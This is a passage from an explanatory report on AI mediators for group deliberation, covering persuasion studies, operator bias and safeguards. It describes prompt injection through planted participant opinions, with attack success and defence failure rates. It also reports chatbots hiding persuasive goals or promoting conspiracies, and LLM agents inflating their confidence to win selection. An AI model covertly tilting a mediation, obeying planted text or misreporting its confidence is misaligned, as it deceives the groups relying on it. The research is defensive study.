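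An equivalence test is more useful, because researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter and then check whether the data rule out anything that large. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) used one to test whether labelling a persuasive chatbot as AI makes it less persuasive. The limit was set at 3.7 points on a 100-point scale. The estimated effect was 0.06 points, with a plausible range from −1.97 to 2.08, so the researchers could conclude that the label made practically no difference. The test took about 500 people per group. A developer who says a mediator is neutral should have to meet a similar standard.

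Even a small bias in an AI mediator could matter if many groups use the same model, because it could tilt thousands of discussions the same way. Human mediators have biases too, but different mediators may lean in different directions.

### What the operator decides before anyone speaks

The council could ask the neighbours "Should we close the road?" or "How should we make the road safer?" The second question gives speed bumps a much better chance. Revel and Pénigaud argue that no "collective will" exists independently of the procedure used to find it, so choices like this one always shape the answer. They compare the output of such tools to a compass, which can suggest a direction, and warn against using that output to make binding decisions.

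The operator also chooses how to combine people's preferences. Tessler and colleagues point out that someone could adjust the voting rule to amplify minority voices. That could be fair if the group agreed to it, but an operator could use the same setting to give its allies more weight. Instructions to the model also affect the result, but in the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues, facilitators shifted one charity's share by up to 5.5 percentage points without being asked to.

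Deliberate instructions can influence people much more. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an LLM. The same models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, depending on their instructions. People rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative than those that argued against them, so a satisfaction survey might not reveal that an operator is misleading its users. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

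Persuasiveness also varies by model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

### How far can an AI move people on purpose?

The best evidence on the upper limit of AI persuasion comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. AI systems and people tried to persuade British adults to support a policy through text conversations. The human persuaders included canvassers from a professional fundraising firm and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and had paid time to research them.

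| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader. When participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p, compared with 6.6p for the canvassers. Most of the effect on opinions had disappeared five to ten months later.

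The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

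Hidden persuasion in everyday use had a much smaller effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point (d = 0.034). Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points (d = 0.36).

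Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into a persuasive conversation. In PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, a researcher who had found strong effects within minutes asks what would happen over years. If eight weeks of hidden arguments barely move people, as Velez and colleagues found, the effects of short experiments don't simply add up over time.

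### What about a mediator that quietly takes sides?

A biased mediator would share features with both of these chatbots. Its aim would be secret, but its users would already have agreed to discuss the topic and read what it wrote. The reassuring argument that chatbots can't force people into a conversation therefore doesn't apply.

The chatbot's effect over eight weeks may have been small because the policy rarely came up, or because the chatbot had to fit its arguments into conversations about something else. Secrecy alone probably doesn't explain the small effect. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, a chatbot told to conceal its persuasive goal still moved people by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale, although participants knew it came from a campaign promoting the policy.

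On the other hand, a mediator has less opportunity to persuade. The AI that beat the debaters usually replied several times, averaging 294 words per reply, whereas the Habermas Machine's first statements were less than half as long as one of those replies. But text can persuade people even when they can't reply to it. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single message, so a single message had about 70% of the effect of a conversation.

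A mediator can also change a decision without changing anyone's mind. The neighbours might sign a statement that mentions a "trial closure" without noticing that it has no end date. None of these persuasion experiments tested this, since each participant talked to the AI alone and didn't have to agree on a text with others. Researchers could randomly give groups either a neutral mediator or one with a hidden lean, and tell them afterwards which one they had. They could measure how often members noticed the lean, whether their critiques corrected it, and what they decided.

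### Planting instructions in an opinion

Participants can also try to steer the result. An LLM processes its operator's instructions and the participants' opinions as one stretch of text, so it may follow an instruction that a participant has disguised as an opinion. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

In the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested whether a participant could steer the result, using opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments. For each of 62 policy questions, Gudiño-Rosero replaced one of the three to six opinions with an instruction to support or oppose the policy. Seven fairly small LLMs then wrote group statements with and without the planted instruction, and software classified each statement as for, against or ambiguous.

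Planted text that supported the policy turned 79% of ambiguous statements and 58% of opposing ones in favour of it. Planted opposition was less effective, turning 49% of ambiguous statements and 35% of favourable ones against the policy. Evenly divided groups, which arguably need a mediator most, were therefore the easiest to manipulate. With nearly all the models, planted text worked more often when it favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties than when it favoured those of left-wing parties that want independence from the UK.

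The thesis then added defences to one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, and measured how often planted text still changed a statement's position:

| Defences | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Software deletes suspected instructions | 47.7% |
| It also reduces each opinion to a position and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| The model also learns to count the positions before it writes | 20.2% |

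The first defence caught 99.3% of the planted instructions and deleted no genuine opinions, yet the failure rate fell by only about ten points. Many of the failures probably had little to do with the instructions. The model was bad at working out what the majority thought, and losing one genuine opinion out of a handful can by itself change a statement. This would explain why teaching the model to count helped most. It also suggests that the 57.9% figure overstates the effect of the planted text.

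The defences have drawbacks. They changed the position of about 15% of statements when nobody had planted anything. Reducing opinions to lists could also remove details that make a compromise possible, such as the time of the shopkeeper's fish delivery. And the detector may become less accurate, because attackers can study any published detector and learn to evade it.

These tests didn't include the Habermas Machine, where group members could object to a manipulated draft. In a group of five, people would probably notice if the statement suddenly favoured one person's view. This would be much harder to notice if the mediator were summarising 1,000 opinions.

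### Exaggerating to pull the compromise

A participant can also steer the result by overstating what they want. Suppose the five neighbours want to close the road for 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 hours a day, and the mediator proposes the average, 3.6 hours. If the neighbour who wants six hours asks for 12, the average rises to 4.8. The middle answer stays at four hours either way, so a mediator that used it would give that neighbour no reason to exaggerate.

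Voting on drafts raises the same problem. Tessler and colleagues warn that a system which adds up the strength of people's preferences is more open to exaggeration. A neighbour who rates a rival draft 1 instead of 3 lowers its average, but may not change their ranking of the drafts. The Habermas Machine uses rankings, which limits this tactic. But with three or more drafts, someone can still sometimes gain by ranking a strong rival last, even if it is really their second choice.

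A member who exaggerates how uncompromising they are might also cause the Habermas Machine's simulated elections to discard moderate drafts before the group sees them and votes. Experiments with the machine don't show how serious this problem is, because the participants had little to gain by exaggerating.

AI representatives might exaggerate for their users. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), LLM agents answered questions and stated their confidence. When selection depended on confidence, they raised their stated confidence by an average of 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1. A payment rule that rewarded accurate confidence cut this increase to 0.070, but 51.6% of the agents still exaggerated enough to pass the selection cutoff. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) describes a way to make honesty the best strategy for sources that supply facts to a summary.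 This method would be hard to apply to opinions, because preferences can't be checked against facts.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. The equivalence test by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggests that this disclosure does little to protect people from persuasion. In their experiment, 98–99% of participants recognised the chatbot as an AI whether or not it was labelled as one.

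People might even be less careful when they know they're dealing with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which everyone talked to an LLM but some people believed it was human. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it. People might fail to challenge a biased draft for the same reason. A mediator that visibly revises its text after criticism could give them more reason to object.

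Disclosing the AI's purpose works better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. This cut the shift in opinion from about 13 points to 6.3. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports that warning people before a conversation partly protects them. Operators therefore have good reason to publish their prompts, but a published prompt doesn't show what a model learned in training, and an operator could publish one prompt and use another. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

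Using several models would make it harder for one model's bias to determine the outcome, especially if participants voted on the drafts without knowing which model wrote them. The differences Chen and colleagues found suggest that the operator shouldn't choose the model alone. However, models can share a weakness. All seven in the thesis were vulnerable to planted instructions, and nearly all were more vulnerable in the same political direction.

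Some indirect evidence supports letting participants reject or change a text, since critiques moved the Habermas Machine's statements towards the minority's views. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes stronger rights, which would let participants see which opinions led to each clause, challenge clauses that misrepresent them and veto the final text. The paper presents this as a design to test, so it doesn't show whether people would use these rights well. The rights also wouldn't protect people from errors they don't notice. Participants in the debate experiments rarely noticed false claims, so someone else needs to check the facts.

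An outside auditor could also check for bias that no single group would see. Tessler and colleagues call for continuous monitoring of whether a mediator follows agreed principles of fairness. With access to the working system, an auditor could run the test with reversed majorities on thousands of sets of opinions, which would reveal much smaller biases than an experiment with a few hundred people. The auditor could also remove one person's opinion and see which clauses change, as the accountability proposal suggests. These checks don't need new participants, so the auditor could repeat them whenever the operator changed the model or its instructions. But they would show only how the text changes. Testing whether a biased text changes a group's decision would still require an experiment with people.
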